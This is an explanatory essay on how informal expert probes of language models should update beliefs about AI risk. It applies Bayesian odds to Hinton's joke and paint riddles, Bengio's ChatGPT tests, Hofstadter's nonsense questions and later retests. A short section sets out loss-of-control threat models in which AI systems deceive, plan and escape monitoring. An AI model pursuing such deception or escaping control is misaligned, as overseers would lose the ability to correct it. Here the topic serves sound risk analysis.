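# How far informal expert probes of machine understanding should move beliefs about AI risk

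## What an informal probe is and how it can count as evidence

An informal probe is a question or small task that an expert makes up and gives to an artificial intelligence (AI) system without a fixed protocol, sample or scoring rule. In the early 2020s, several leading researchers gave such questions to a language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The answers surprised them, and some then changed their beliefs about the future of humanity. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, was prompted to do so by a chatbot's explanation of a joke he had made up, according to Confino (2024), in *Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is both AI pioneer and front man*.

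Yoshua Bengio, whose research on neural networks contributed to the design of today's language models, described his own change of mind in 2023. He recounts in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, he immediately looked for failures and found some incoherent outputs. Within a month or two, he was impressed anyway. He had thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, but now estimated 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. He began to read more about safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He had already met the argument for danger in a preprint of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, but had considered it a concern for the distant future, so ChatGPT mostly changed his view of the timing. His new estimate also drew on his two years of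 work on a training method that might supply the deliberate reasoning ChatGPT lacked.

### How a probe differs from other tests

Informal probes are similar to what users call "vibe-testing". *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) defines this as adapting both what one asks a model and the criteria by which one judges the reply. Of the 51 volunteers in the paper's survey, 82% had done it, and 86% had encountered a model that felt significantly different from what its test scores suggested. Nearly all the volunteers were technical people who answered a call on social media, so the percentages are weak evidence about users in general. People who vibe-test usually want to choose a tool for their own work, whereas an expert with an informal probe wants to learn what kind of thing the machine is, and perhaps how soon better ones will come.

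A benchmark is a standardised test. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes the usual form as a set of questions, each with a single correct response, that yields a score. A benchmark's designers decide the questions and the scoring before any model answers, and anyone can run the same test on the next model.

In a controlled experiment, researchers change one feature of the task, hold the rest constant and see whether the result changes. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) gives an example. BERT, an early language model from Google, came close to human performance on a test that asked which of two statements fitted a given argument. One research group noticed that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped to predict the right choice. When the group altered the data so that these words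 no longer predicted the answer, BERT's performance fell to roughly that of random guessing. An expert who had read BERT's correct answers one at a time would have had little chance of noticing that it relied on these words.

In a staged demonstration, the developer picks the task, normally knowing that the system can do it, and chooses which result the audience sees. An expert who makes up a question sees whatever answer the system gives. A bet tests a forecast. Two people agree beforehand on a condition, a deadline and a way of settling disputes, and neither can revise the terms once the system has performed.

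An informal probe has some advantages over a benchmark. The expert can ask a new question that no developer has tuned a model to answer, then follow up by pressing on a vague phrase or changing a detail to see whether the answer changes with it. Someone who has spent forty years on a subject can also tell a real answer from a fluent evasion, which a scoring script often cannot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar advantage in red-teaming, where evaluators search a system for weaknesses and can tailor their inputs to that system. It adds that researchers have questioned whether red-teaming results are reproducible, since they depend on the team's members, their instructions and the number of rounds.

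An informal probe has the same problem to a greater degree, starting with the sample. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and a separate procedure then picks one. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) therefore distinguishes the distribution a model has learned from any particular sample of its output. A single reply is one draw, and asking the same question again may produce a better or worse answer.

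The result of an informal probe also depends on who decides what counts as a good answer, and when. Bengio found both failures and successes in ChatGPT, and he had no rule set in advance for weighing them. The result also depends heavily on how the question is worded. Itzhak and colleagues had language models rewrite programming problems to suit a particular kind of user, then judge two rival models' solutions from that user's point of view. When OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was compared with its older GPT-4o for a beginner, one model's win rate rose from 9% on the original problems to 94% on the rewritten ones. With neutral rewording, it was 8%. Human judges also readily attribute understanding to a machine that shows even a hint of humanlike language, which Mitchell and Krakauer call the Eliza effect, after a simple chatbot of the 1960s.

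### Two senses of "understanding"

Experts who report on their probes often say whether the machine understood. "Understand" has two senses, and a machine can understand in one sense but not the other.

In one sense, understanding a subject means performing well across it, reliably and flexibly. *Understanding Understanding* (Leyton-Brown and Shoham, 2024) formalizes this by defining a domain as a set of questions, each with a probability, and scoring every answer between 0 and 1. A person or machine understands the domain if its average score clears a fairly high bar, for example 0.7, and its chance of giving a ridiculous answer, one that scores 0, is negligible, for example below 0.001. It can still give some wrong answers or say "I don't know". The second condition matches how people judge each other. If a student does well on calculus but occasionally insists that 7 is an even number,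 the examiner will doubt the student's other answers.

Under this definition, a single question is a very small sample. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest as a rule of thumb that 1,000 randomly chosen questions are often enough to estimate the average score, and that 10,000 are often appropriate for estimating the rate of ridiculous answers. After ten sensible replies out of ten, a tester can be 95% confident only that the rate of ridiculous answers is below about 26%. After one sensible reply, the bound is 95%, which is close to no information. These bounds also assume that questions are drawn at random from the domain, and an expert's favourite question is not.

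They describe one way to learn more from a question, which is to ask the machine to explain its answer. If the machine states the procedure that led to its answer, and that procedure would also settle a thousand similar questions, the tester learns something about all of them. This is presumably part of why experts like to ask models for explanations. But it works only if the procedure is unambiguous and the machine really uses it, and an explanation of a joke meets neither condition very well.

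In the other sense, understanding means having the right inner workings. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that converses sensibly by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Most people feel that it would understand nothing, however well it talked. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, propose three tiers of internal structure that would make a language model unlike Blockhead. At the lowest tier, the model has an internal representation that ties together the many ways of referring to one thing. At the second, it connects such representations into facts and keeps track as the facts change. At the top, it replaces memorised facts with a compact mechanism that generates them.

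Evidence for these tiers comes from examining the model's internals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for doing this, contrasts them with behavioural analysis, which studies only inputs and outputs. Beckmann and Queloz cite work on Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the company Anthropic, in which researchers found an internal pattern that became active at mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages, and at pictures of it. When they raised the pattern's activity to ten times its normal maximum, the model said that it was the bridge. This intervention showed that the pattern helped produce the output, which conversation alone could not have shown. Beckmann and Queloz also argue that crude shortcuts persist in the same model alongside the deeper mechanisms, so a good answer to one question doesn't show which of them produced it.

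An informal probe is a behavioural test, so it gives direct evidence about performance but only indirect evidence about inner workings. Much of the public disagreement about machine understanding conflates the two. Mitchell and Krakauer report a 2022 survey in which 480 language-processing researchers split 51% to 49% on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense". The question didn't specify whether understanding meant performance or inner workings, so each respondent could choose. In July 2026, Keller and Eisenmann still described what performance reveals about cognition as highly disputed. Both meanings also raise the question of construct validity, which is whether a task measures the property the tester has in mind.

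### What "AI risk" covers

AI risk is the risk that advanced AI with aims its makers did not intend causes a catastrophe for humanity. The term excludes deliberate misuse by people, which Bengio also fears. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the related term "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For that to happen, the systems would need sufficient capabilities and a propensity to use them harmfully, and people would have to deploy them where the systems had the access and opportunity to do damage. Experts disagree about all of this. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

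The paper defines the relevant capabilities, including deception and planning, purely by a system's observable outputs and their effects. Understanding in the performance sense is therefore what matters for the capability condition, and a Blockhead that could plan and deceive would satisfy it.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, or what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls a degree of belief. An update is a change of credence in response to evidence. Bayes' rule says how large the update should be, and it is simplest in terms of odds. A credence of 20% means odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E, with the upright bar read as "given", the rule is:

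P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)] × [P(H) / P(not H)]

The last factor is the odds before the evidence, and the left-hand side is the odds after it. The middle factor is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose a researcher is 20% confident that a certain model understands jokes. She estimates that a model with understanding would explain her new joke correctly 90% of the time, and that one without it would do so 30% of the time, by luck or by some shortcut. If the model explains the joke correctly, the likelihood ratio is 90/30, or 3, so her odds rise from 1 to 4 to 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3/7, or about 43%. If it fails, the ratio is 10/70, and her confidence drops to about 3%.

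The tutorial *Introduction to Bayes rule odds form* uses the same figures for a medical test and points out that a test with rates of 60% and 20% would give equally strong evidence, because only the ratio matters. An answer with a probability of 3% under one hypothesis and 1% under the other is much more surprising than the researcher's result, but it should move her beliefs just as far. An answer that is equally improbable under both hypotheses should not move them at all, however much it surprises her. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* puts it, evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors, so to judge how strong a piece of evidence an answer is, an expert has to specify the competing hypotheses and how likely the answer would be under each.

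Informal probes are weakest at estimating how often a system without understanding would give the same reply as one that understood. An expert can usually make a fair guess at how a system that understood would reply, but nobody has good intuitions about what a program can do with more text than a person could read in many lifetimes. While BERT's test still contained the telltale words, a model that merely followed them could score nearly as well as a human, so BERT's high score had a likelihood ratio not far from 1. Once the words were removed, a model that understood would be expected to score higher than one that had only followed them.

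### From an answer to a danger

Someone who becomes more confident that AI will cause a catastrophe because a model answered well is inferring that the model understands, that its understanding shows general ability, that this ability means very capable AI will arrive early, and that early arrival increases the danger.

Each step can fail on its own. The model may have found the answer in its training text. It may understand jokes but be poor at planning. It may be good at most things but already be near the limit of what its design allows. Capable machines may come soon but have no tendency to do harm, or be under controls that work.

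Uncertainty at each step weakens the evidence. Suppose the 90% and 30% from the joke still hold, and the answer bears on catastrophe only through understanding. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that models of this kind are 60% likely to understand in a world headed for catastrophe and 40% likely to in a world that is not. The good answer then has a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66 in the first world, and 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54 in the second. The likelihood ratio is 3 for understanding but only about 1.2 for catastrophe. The good answer therefore raises a 20% credence in understanding to 43%, but a 20% credence in catastrophe to only about 23%. Any further uncertain step of the same kind brings the ratio closer to 1.

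An answer can also be evidence about danger whether or not the model understands anything. Bengio noticed that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, reasoned visibly better than its predecessor, though probably nothing fundamental had changed except for more computing power and longer training or better data. That is evidence about how fast AI will improve.

Researchers in the field often split a large question into parts like this. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio breaks the risk of catastrophe into four probabilities. Since nobody knows the right values for these, he recommends averaging the result over a range of values, for example from a poll of experts. Experiments can give only limited help with the last step, from capable machines to harm, because, as Bengio observes, people have no experience with machines more intellectually capable than themselves, and so no statistics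 on what is safe.

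## Success as evidence in Hinton's jokes and riddles

Hinton says that explaining why a joke is funny was his test for machine understanding long before any machine passed it. It "had always been a criterion for me", he told the podcaster Alex Kantrowitz, in a remark that appears in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding*. He reasoned that anyone who can see why a joke is funny has to understand quite a lot. A criterion chosen in advance gives better evidence, because a tester who has already seen the answer can usually find some standard that it meets. But the evidence that Hinton chose this one in advance is his own later recollection.

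### The joke explanations

The first model to impress Hinton was PaLM, a large language model that Google announced in 2022, while he was working there half-time. At a University of Toronto seminar, he said that PaLM "could actually explain why a joke was funny". Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke* reports his recognition of that ability as one of two realisations behind his pessimism.

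Hinton gives no joke, explanation or count of failures in either remark, and the strength of the evidence depends on such details. If PaLM's developers wrote the jokes themselves, the model could not have memorised explanations of them. If they first showed it some jokes with good explanations, it had a pattern to follow. And if they published only the explanations that came out well, outsiders saw only selected successes. Hinton may have seen more than outsiders did. He told Kantrowitz that Google's chatbots were "very good" at explaining jokes, which suggests more than one success.

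*Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (Rothman, 2023) gives a fuller account of the joke Hinton made up himself. Hinton likes to answer emails with a single rude sentence, and when someone from Fox News asked for an interview, he eventually wrote, "Fox News is an oxy moron." On a whim, he asked ChatGPT to explain the joke. It replied that the sentence implied Fox News was fake news. Hinton then drew its attention to the gap between "oxy" and "moron", and this time ChatGPT compared the channel to OxyContin, an addictive painkiller. Rothman reports that Hinton was astonished.

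The first reply deals with the ordinary word "oxymoron", and calling something a contradiction in terms is such a common insult that a model could explain it from familiar examples. The second reply is more impressive, but it came after a hint that revealed there was more to find and where to look. ChatGPT still had to connect "oxy" with the drug, and the drug with a television channel, neither of which was in the hint.

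Whether this exchange is evidence of understanding depends on how often a system without understanding would succeed after the hint. Suppose, for illustration, that a system that understands jokes would find the second meaning unaided 50% of the time, and one that doesn't would find it 10% of the time. ChatGPT's initial failure then has a likelihood ratio of 50/90, or about 0.56, which counts against understanding. Suppose also that after the hint the first system would succeed 95% of the time and the second 60%, a ratio of about 1.6. Multiplying the two ratios gives 0.88, so the exchange should leave the tester slightly less confident that ChatGPT understands jokes. But if a system without understanding would succeed after the hint only 20% of the time, the product is about 2.6, which is modest evidence for understanding. Hinton's astonishment makes sense if he assumed something like the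 20% figure, though he had no way to measure it.

### The house-painting riddle

In May 2023, days after announcing that he was leaving Google, Hinton described another probe at the EmTech Digital conference. According to Coconote's transcript, *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future*, he had told GPT-4 that some rooms in his house were white, some blue and some yellow, and that yellow paint fades to white within a year. He then asked what he should do if he wanted all the rooms to be white in two years. GPT-4 advised him to paint the blue rooms yellow.

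Hinton told the audience, "That's not the natural solution but it works". He hadn't expected GPT-4 to solve the problem, which requires some understanding of fading and of how events unfold over time. He said this kind of reasoning had been very hard to achieve with symbolic AI, the older approach of programming explicit rules for manipulating symbols. He put the model's reasoning at an IQ of "like 80 or 90 or something".

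That October, he typed almost the same riddle into GPT-4 for the television programme *60 Minutes*. The CBS News (2023) transcript, *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks of advanced AI*, describes the riddle as a test he devised. GPT-4 began to answer within a second. This time, it advised repainting the blue rooms and leaving the yellow ones, which would fade before the deadline. It added that painting the yellow rooms white would waste resources, and that the colour might be off when the yellow faded. "I didn't even think of that!" Hinton said. When the interviewer asked whether GPT-4 understood, he replied, "I believe it definitely understands, yes."

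The two answers together are better evidence than either alone. A model that had memorised one solution would be less likely to produce two different ones that both work. But Hinton counted both the natural answer and the strange one as successes. A sceptic could say that GPT-4 had merely applied the rule "yellow becomes white" wherever it fitted, because a system that understood what a householder wants would not suggest a year of yellow walls. Hinton had set no scoring rule that would settle this. The warning about colour is also doubtful, since a good fresh coat hides the old paint. A strict marker might have given the warning no credit, or deducted some for it.

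By October, Hinton also knew that GPT-4 could solve the riddle. If he expected it to succeed whether or not it understood, its success should hardly have changed his view of its understanding. In the broadcast he was demonstrating a result he already knew, although it was new to most viewers.

### Hinton's argument from prediction

Hinton's belief that language models understand rests both on these probes and on an argument about how the models learn. They learn by predicting the next word, which is why critics call them glorified autocomplete. Hinton told Rothman that to be really good at predicting the next word, "you have to understand what's being said", so training a model to predict well forces it to understand. On *60 Minutes*, the riddle came directly after this argument, as proof of it.

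Hinton uses another probe in a similar way. In *Geoffrey Hinton*, a podcast interview by the software company Sana, he describes asking GPT-4 why a compost heap is like an atom bomb, a question he says most people can't answer. He says GPT-4 replied that the energies and timescales were very different, but that a hotter compost heap generates heat faster, and a bomb with more neutrons produces neutrons faster. Hinton concludes that the model has understood chain reactions in general. He believes that models have to find such common structure to fit so much knowledge into a limited number of connections, and that they must therefore have found hundreds of analogies that people have not yet noticed.

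One answer about compost cannot support a claim about hundreds of undiscovered analogies. That claim rests mostly on the theory of compression. The answer is a single example of what the theory predicts, and other theories predict it too. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims for neural networks, has described an earlier model, GPT-3, as a master of pastiche, or "glorified cut and paste". If some text in the training data had already compared compost with bombs, pastiche could also have produced the answer. In *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument*, Marcus adds a general point from cognitive psychology, that many different mechanisms can cause the same behaviour.

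However, Hinton has not always concluded that a machine understands when it writes plausible text. In about 2011, he and two graduate students, Ilya Sutskever and James Martens, trained a network to predict the next character in Wikipedia text. He told Sana that the network looked as though it understood, but that they "could never quite believe" it did. The later models did something that this network had not.

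### The other cause of his alarm

Hinton told Kantrowitz that the jokes were one of two things that together made him realise how dangerous AI was. The other was the way neural networks share information, according to Information Age's account of the Toronto seminar. People pass on knowledge a sentence at a time, which Hinton compares to swapping bytes, while neural networks can share gigabytes.

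At EmTech Digital, Hinton explained how copies of a digital model share what they learn. A model can run as 10,000 identical copies on different machines, each studying different data. Each copy calculates how to change its connection strengths, and then all the copies apply the average of those changes. Every copy therefore gains from data that only one of them has seen. In *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Brown quotes him as saying, "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it." A person who has learned quantum mechanics can't copy the connection strengths into someone else's brain, because no two brains are wired alike.

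Hinton also argued from efficiency. Language models then had about a trillion connections and the human brain about 100 trillion, yet he guessed that GPT-4 knew perhaps a thousand times as much as a person. He took this to mean that backpropagation, the standard method for adjusting a network's connections, might be a much better learning procedure than the brain's.

In some accounts, Hinton attributes his change of mind entirely to the advantages of digital intelligence. He told the podcaster Steven Bartlett that he began to worry when he realised that digital intelligence has something that makes it far superior to biological intelligence, and he went on to discuss how people share what they learn, according to a transcript in The Singju Post. On StarTalk, also transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that what made him "really nervous" at the beginning of 2023 was the idea that digital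 intelligence might simply be better than ours. These accounts don't contradict the one about jokes, since someone who changed his mind for several reasons might well emphasise different ones on different days. But they do suggest that the jokes were not the whole explanation, and perhaps not the largest part of it.

A rough calculation supports this. The earlier illustrative figures gave models a 60% chance of understanding if the world is headed for catastrophe and a 40% chance if it is not. With those figures, even a joke that proved understanding would multiply the odds of catastrophe by only 60/40, or 1.5. A researcher whose credence in catastrophe rises from 2% to 10% has multiplied the odds by about 5.4, so something other than the joke must account for the remaining factor of about 3.6.

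Some of Hinton's concern about AI risk could come from pooled learning, in which copies of a model share what each one learns. That concern doesn't depend on any particular answer from a chatbot. But pooling is much more worrying if the copies share real competence, so pooled learning and the apparent competence in a chatbot's answers reinforce each other as causes of concern.

The jokes can also matter by removing an objection. In a 2024 interview for the University of Edinburgh, Hinton said many people dismissed the existential threat as science fiction because they thought language models were "stochastic parrots", programs that string words together without understanding anything. He thought this was "deeply wrong". If someone's low credence in AI risk rests mainly on the parrot theory, good evidence against the theory should raise it a lot. Someone who never accepted the theory, or who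 thinks a skilled enough model could be just as dangerous without understanding anything, has much less reason to revise their estimate.

Bengio drew on both his own research and ChatGPT's replies when he changed his mind, much as Hinton also drew on his thinking about digital copies. Bengio's evidence from conversation was broader than a single joke, and he used it mainly to revise his estimate of timing, which required fewer steps of inference than predicting catastrophe from a joke.

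*'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hinton joined 400 scientists in October 2026 in calling for a global body to contain AI. Yet a recent summary by CEOInterviews describes him as slightly more optimistic than a year or two earlier that people could design AI systems that care about humans. Models' success at jokes and riddles can hardly explain that shift, since they have only become better at them.

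### What one success proves

A correct answer proves that the system can do the task at least once under the conditions of the test. This refutes the view that no such system could ever do it, and many people held views like this about language models in 2022 and 2023. But one correct answer is only weak evidence of how often the system would succeed.

A success is even weaker evidence if the tester tried several times and reported only the best result. If each independent try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A system that succeeds 20% of the time has about a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries.

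Suppose that a system with understanding would succeed on 90% of tries and one without it on 20%. If the tester tries once and reports the result whatever it is, a success has a likelihood ratio of 4.5. The ratio falls quickly if the audience hears only about the best of several tries:

| Tries | Chance that the 20% system succeeds at least once | Likelihood ratio of "it succeeded" |
| --- | --- | --- |
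| 1 | 20% | 4.5 |
| 5 | 67% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 89% | 1.1 |
| 20 | 99% | 1.0 |

Counting the discarded tries may even reverse the conclusion. Suppose the system succeeded once in five tries and the audience heard only about the success. On these figures, the full record would favour the system without understanding by about 900 to 1.

Selection can happen without anyone meaning to mislead. If a hundred researchers each try one question, the few who are astonished will tell their colleagues, and the rest will probably forget it. Nothing in the accounts of Hinton's probes suggests that he hid failures. The restart on *60 Minutes* followed his own typing mistake. In 2025 he showed an interviewer GPT-4 failing a simple riddle about a girl called Sally, as reported in Business Today's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton says he trusts OpenAI's GPT-4 chatbot* (2025). But his stories became famous because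 they were striking, so their audience should give them somewhat less weight, even if Hinton need not.

A system's best attempt is the right evidence for some questions about danger. A system that breaks into a computer network on one try in five is dangerous if it can keep trying and can tell when it has succeeded. Selective reporting is more misleading when the claim is about understanding, because understanding in the performance sense requires reliability.

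### Choosing the questions

A tester can also select the questions. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 that the public could not yet use. They worried that the model might have seen standard benchmarks in training, so they made up new, difficult tasks and judged the answers themselves. They considered this approach closer to psychology than to machine learning, and acknowledged that it was subjective and informal.

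In its best-known task, "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams. The result was crude but recognisable. When given the code with the horn removed and asked to put it back, GPT-4 added it in the right place. It also received the original request three times over a month, while OpenAI was still refining it, and its drawings improved. The paper concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early and incomplete form of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad abilities at roughly the human level.

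Removing the horn was a good follow-up, because the model could not have used a memorised drawing to find the head in the altered code. Hinton's single exchanges include no test as informative as this. The paper also describes failures, including some in arithmetic and in tasks that required planning ahead. But the team chose which tasks to try and which to publish, Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, and outsiders could not repeat the tests on the same version of the model.

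Later that year, Arkoudas (2023) used much the same approach and reached the opposite conclusion. In *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, he put together 21 varied reasoning problems and analysed GPT-4's performance on each in detail. He acknowledged that GPT-4 was an impressive improvement on its predecessor, but concluded that it could not reason.

The two papers' results are easier to reconcile than their conclusions. A model can restore a unicorn's horn and still fail at logic puzzles. The Microsoft team's examples show that GPT-4 sometimes does things that look like reasoning, and Arkoudas's show that it doesn't reason reliably. Neither collection is a random sample from a defined set of problems, so neither gives a success rate. Someone who read only one of the papers could easily have become far too confident. Models released since then reason much better than GPT-4 did, so the papers' verdicts on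 AI are now mainly of historical interest, but the sampling problem remains.

### From one answer to other tasks

When Hinton concludes from jokes that a model understands "quite a lot", he is inferring from one task to many others. This inference works well for people because human abilities tend to occur together. Someone who can explain a subtle pun can nearly always follow a story and plan a trip. Testing is needed to find out whether the same abilities occur together in a language model.

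In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people make this kind of inference. They asked online participants to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed each participant how a model had answered a different question, and asked for a new estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks and included law, mathematics and logic puzzles. They collected 18,972 of these before-and-after judgements.

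For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates, so the researchers trained a small language model to predict which pairs would change people's minds and used it to choose more of them. Its predictions were fairly accurate, so people's generalisations follow a pattern. For instance, a correct answer about human rights could affect beliefs about a related question, but a correct answer about a television sitcom did not affect beliefs about arithmetic. The predicted chance that someone would change their estimate was higher after a wrong answer (46% on average) than after a right one (32%).

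The researchers then tested these expectations against eight models. They scored each model on how well its performance matched what people would expect after seeing one answer, and varied the penalty for trusting it on questions it got wrong. For someone who would use a model if they thought it more than 50% likely to be right, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. For someone who required 99% confidence, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and the much smaller Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392. The researchers suggest that larger models can create false confidence, because people see them answer more questions correctly and then trust them on questions they can't answer.

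An example in the paper shows how a better model can lead to worse results. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is normally easier. A user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem will naturally trust it on single-variable problems, where it will fail. The study found real cases of this kind in Llama-2, an open model from Meta. Llama-2 correctly tracked which players had swapped positions in a football match, then failed on an almost identically worded problem. It also correctly answered a question about what Hume thought morality was based on, but could not tell which of two simple scenarios described a clear moral wrong.

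This is fairly direct evidence against trusting human intuition about what one good answer implies, but it has limits. The gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca at the 99% threshold is only 0.013. The researchers did not ask people about each of the eight systems, so the scores depend on their model of how people generalise. The participants were ordinary internet users who saw one answer at a time, whereas Hinton had spent fifty years on neural networks and could ask follow-up questions. The study also covers only models from 2023 and earlier, and people may have since learned where models tend to fail.

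Expertise in AI does not remove the problem, because the inference usually depends on other fields too. In 2016, Hinton predicted that radiologists would stop reading scans within five years. CEOInterviews reports that he now accepts he was wrong, partly because cheaper scans can increase demand for them, and partly because he had not fully understood what radiologists do. He knew a great deal about how networks learn to recognise images, but the prediction also depended on how much of a radiologist's job consisted of recognising images. Similarly, inferring danger from a language model's skill at explaining jokes depends on whether that skill goes with skill at planning or deception. Researchers can find this out only by measuring all of these skills across many models.

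## Failure as evidence in the questions of Hofstadter and Knuth

Some experts choose questions that they expect a machine to get wrong. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and his colleague David Bender did this by asking GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model, about absurd events and impossible objects. Hofstadter published nine of the exchanges in *The Economist* that June, under the title *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*. GPT-3 put the world record for walking across the English Channel at 18 hours and 33 minutes, gave 13 October 2017 as the date of Egypt's second trip across the Golden Gate Bridge, and replied that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast.

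Hofstadter called GPT-3 "cluelessly clueless", meaning that it had no idea that it had no idea what it was talking about. He concluded that there were "no concepts" behind the answers, only an enormous amount of absorbed text. He thought most people missed this because they asked questions whose answers were already in public text.

Hofstadter had a good reason to ask strange questions, since a system that understands and one that merely remembers will both do well on familiar ones. But his conclusion that GPT-3 lacked concepts also requires that a system with concepts would have objected to the nonsense. GPT-3 may have answered because it was trained to continue text, and an exact number is a plausible continuation of a question that asks for a record. One reader compared it to a student who doesn't follow an exam question but assumes that the teacher expects an answer. If Hofstadter and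 Bender asked everything in one session, each silly reply also became part of the text that GPT-3 was continuing. The essay doesn't give the prompt, the settings or the number of questions they tried.

*The Economist* published nearly the opposite conclusion that month. In *Artificial neural networks are making strides towards consciousness* (2022), Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who led an AI team at Google, recounted describing a playground scene to the company's model LaMDA. Lucy gives Mateo a dandelion and glances at Ramesh. Mateo squishes the flower, and Ramesh looks grimly satisfied. LaMDA suggested that Lucy might feel slighted, and that Ramesh might be pleased she was learning that Mateo was not always a good playmate. Agüera y Arcas took this to be a model of what one child believed about another's beliefs. When he began having such conversations the year before, he felt "the ground shift"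 under his feet. In a longer essay from the same spring, *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?*, he argued that statistics amount to understanding "in any falsifiable sense".

These two sets of answers are compatible, since a model could follow a playground quarrel and still invent a record for walking across the sea. The conclusions differ mostly because each man asked the kind of question that suited his view. Agüera y Arcas also helped LaMDA, much as Hinton helped ChatGPT with his joke, by asking why Ramesh might be pleased if he had tried to play with Lucy earlier. He acknowledged that such models made "absurd blunders", but the only fault in his transcript is a grammatical error.

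### Retests with a different prompt

A partial remedy for GPT-3's nonsense answers had already existed for two years. In 2020, Kevin Lacker found that GPT-3 would give a number when asked how many eyes the sun has. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI responded by adding an introduction to the prompt. The introduction described an AI that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense, and gave two examples of nonsense.

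*Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* reports a longer trial of this prompt, with more examples added. GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions and 7 of 36 sensible ones, so it was about 4.8 times as likely to reject a nonsense question as a sensible one. Five of the seven sensible questions it rejected were ones it could not have answered, such as one asking for the Gmail password of Google's co-founder Larry Page. The trial led its author to remark that one can prove GPT-3 knows how to do something but can't prove that it doesn't, because a slightly different prompt may get a much better result.

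The same trial also contains evidence for Hofstadter's side. The prompt gave "Where do rocks learn to play piano?" as an example of nonsense, and GPT-3 then rejected the question of where people learn to play piano. It rejected six of eight sensible questions that resembled the nonsense examples, which are not included in the tally of 36. GPT-3 seems to have relied partly on which words appeared in the question.

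In June 2022 a post on the forum LessWrong, *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, tried a similar prompt on Hofstadter and Bender's own questions. The poster tossed a coin before each question to decide whether it would be real or nonsensical, ran the test once, and published that run. GPT-3 reliably told the two kinds apart. The post also points out that a Sudanese refugee almost walked across the Channel in 2015, through the tunnel, so one of the nonsense questions arguably made sense.

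A commenter on the post objected that the new prompt made the task far easier because it included a warning that some questions would be nonsense. He guessed that a model would normally give any question a 1 in 10,000 chance of being nonsense, and that the warning would raise this to about 1 in 3. If the model rejects a question once it is 80% confident that the question is nonsense, it needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 40,000 when it starts from 1 in 10,000, but only 8 when it starts from 1 in 3. A crude clue might be enough for a ratio of 8, such as "Obama" and "prime number" in the same sentence. On this argument, only Hofstadter's version tested whether GPT-3 understood the question well enough to overcome a strong expectation that it made sense.

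Davis (2022), a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that GPT-3 was really separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. He allowed it a third reply, "I don't know", and asked questions that were odd but meaningful. GPT-3 replied "yo be real" when he asked whether there are any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand, and "I don't know" when he asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. Davis judged that it sorted the questions better than chance but was "certainly not reliable".

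Changing the settings also changed the results. One reader on LessWrong tried a list of obscure questions and got several overconfident answers. Another reran most of the list, but had the software generate 20 replies to each question and return the best. This time, GPT-3 stated that there was no record of an undersea tunnel from Madagascar to Africa. But it replied "yo be real" when asked whether ten elephants could fit in a Tesla, a question it had answered correctly in the first reader's run. The prompt, the settings and the number of tries are called elicitation. Here, changing the elicitation took GPT-3 from seeming unable to recognize what it didn't know to seeming fairly good at it.

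The retests refute the claim that GPT-3 couldn't tell sense from nonsense at all, but they don't show that it had a firm grasp of the difference. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than six months after Hofstadter's essay, and a reader of the LessWrong post reported that it handled all of his questions without any special prompt. By then the questions had been public for months, so this is weaker evidence than success on new questions would have been.

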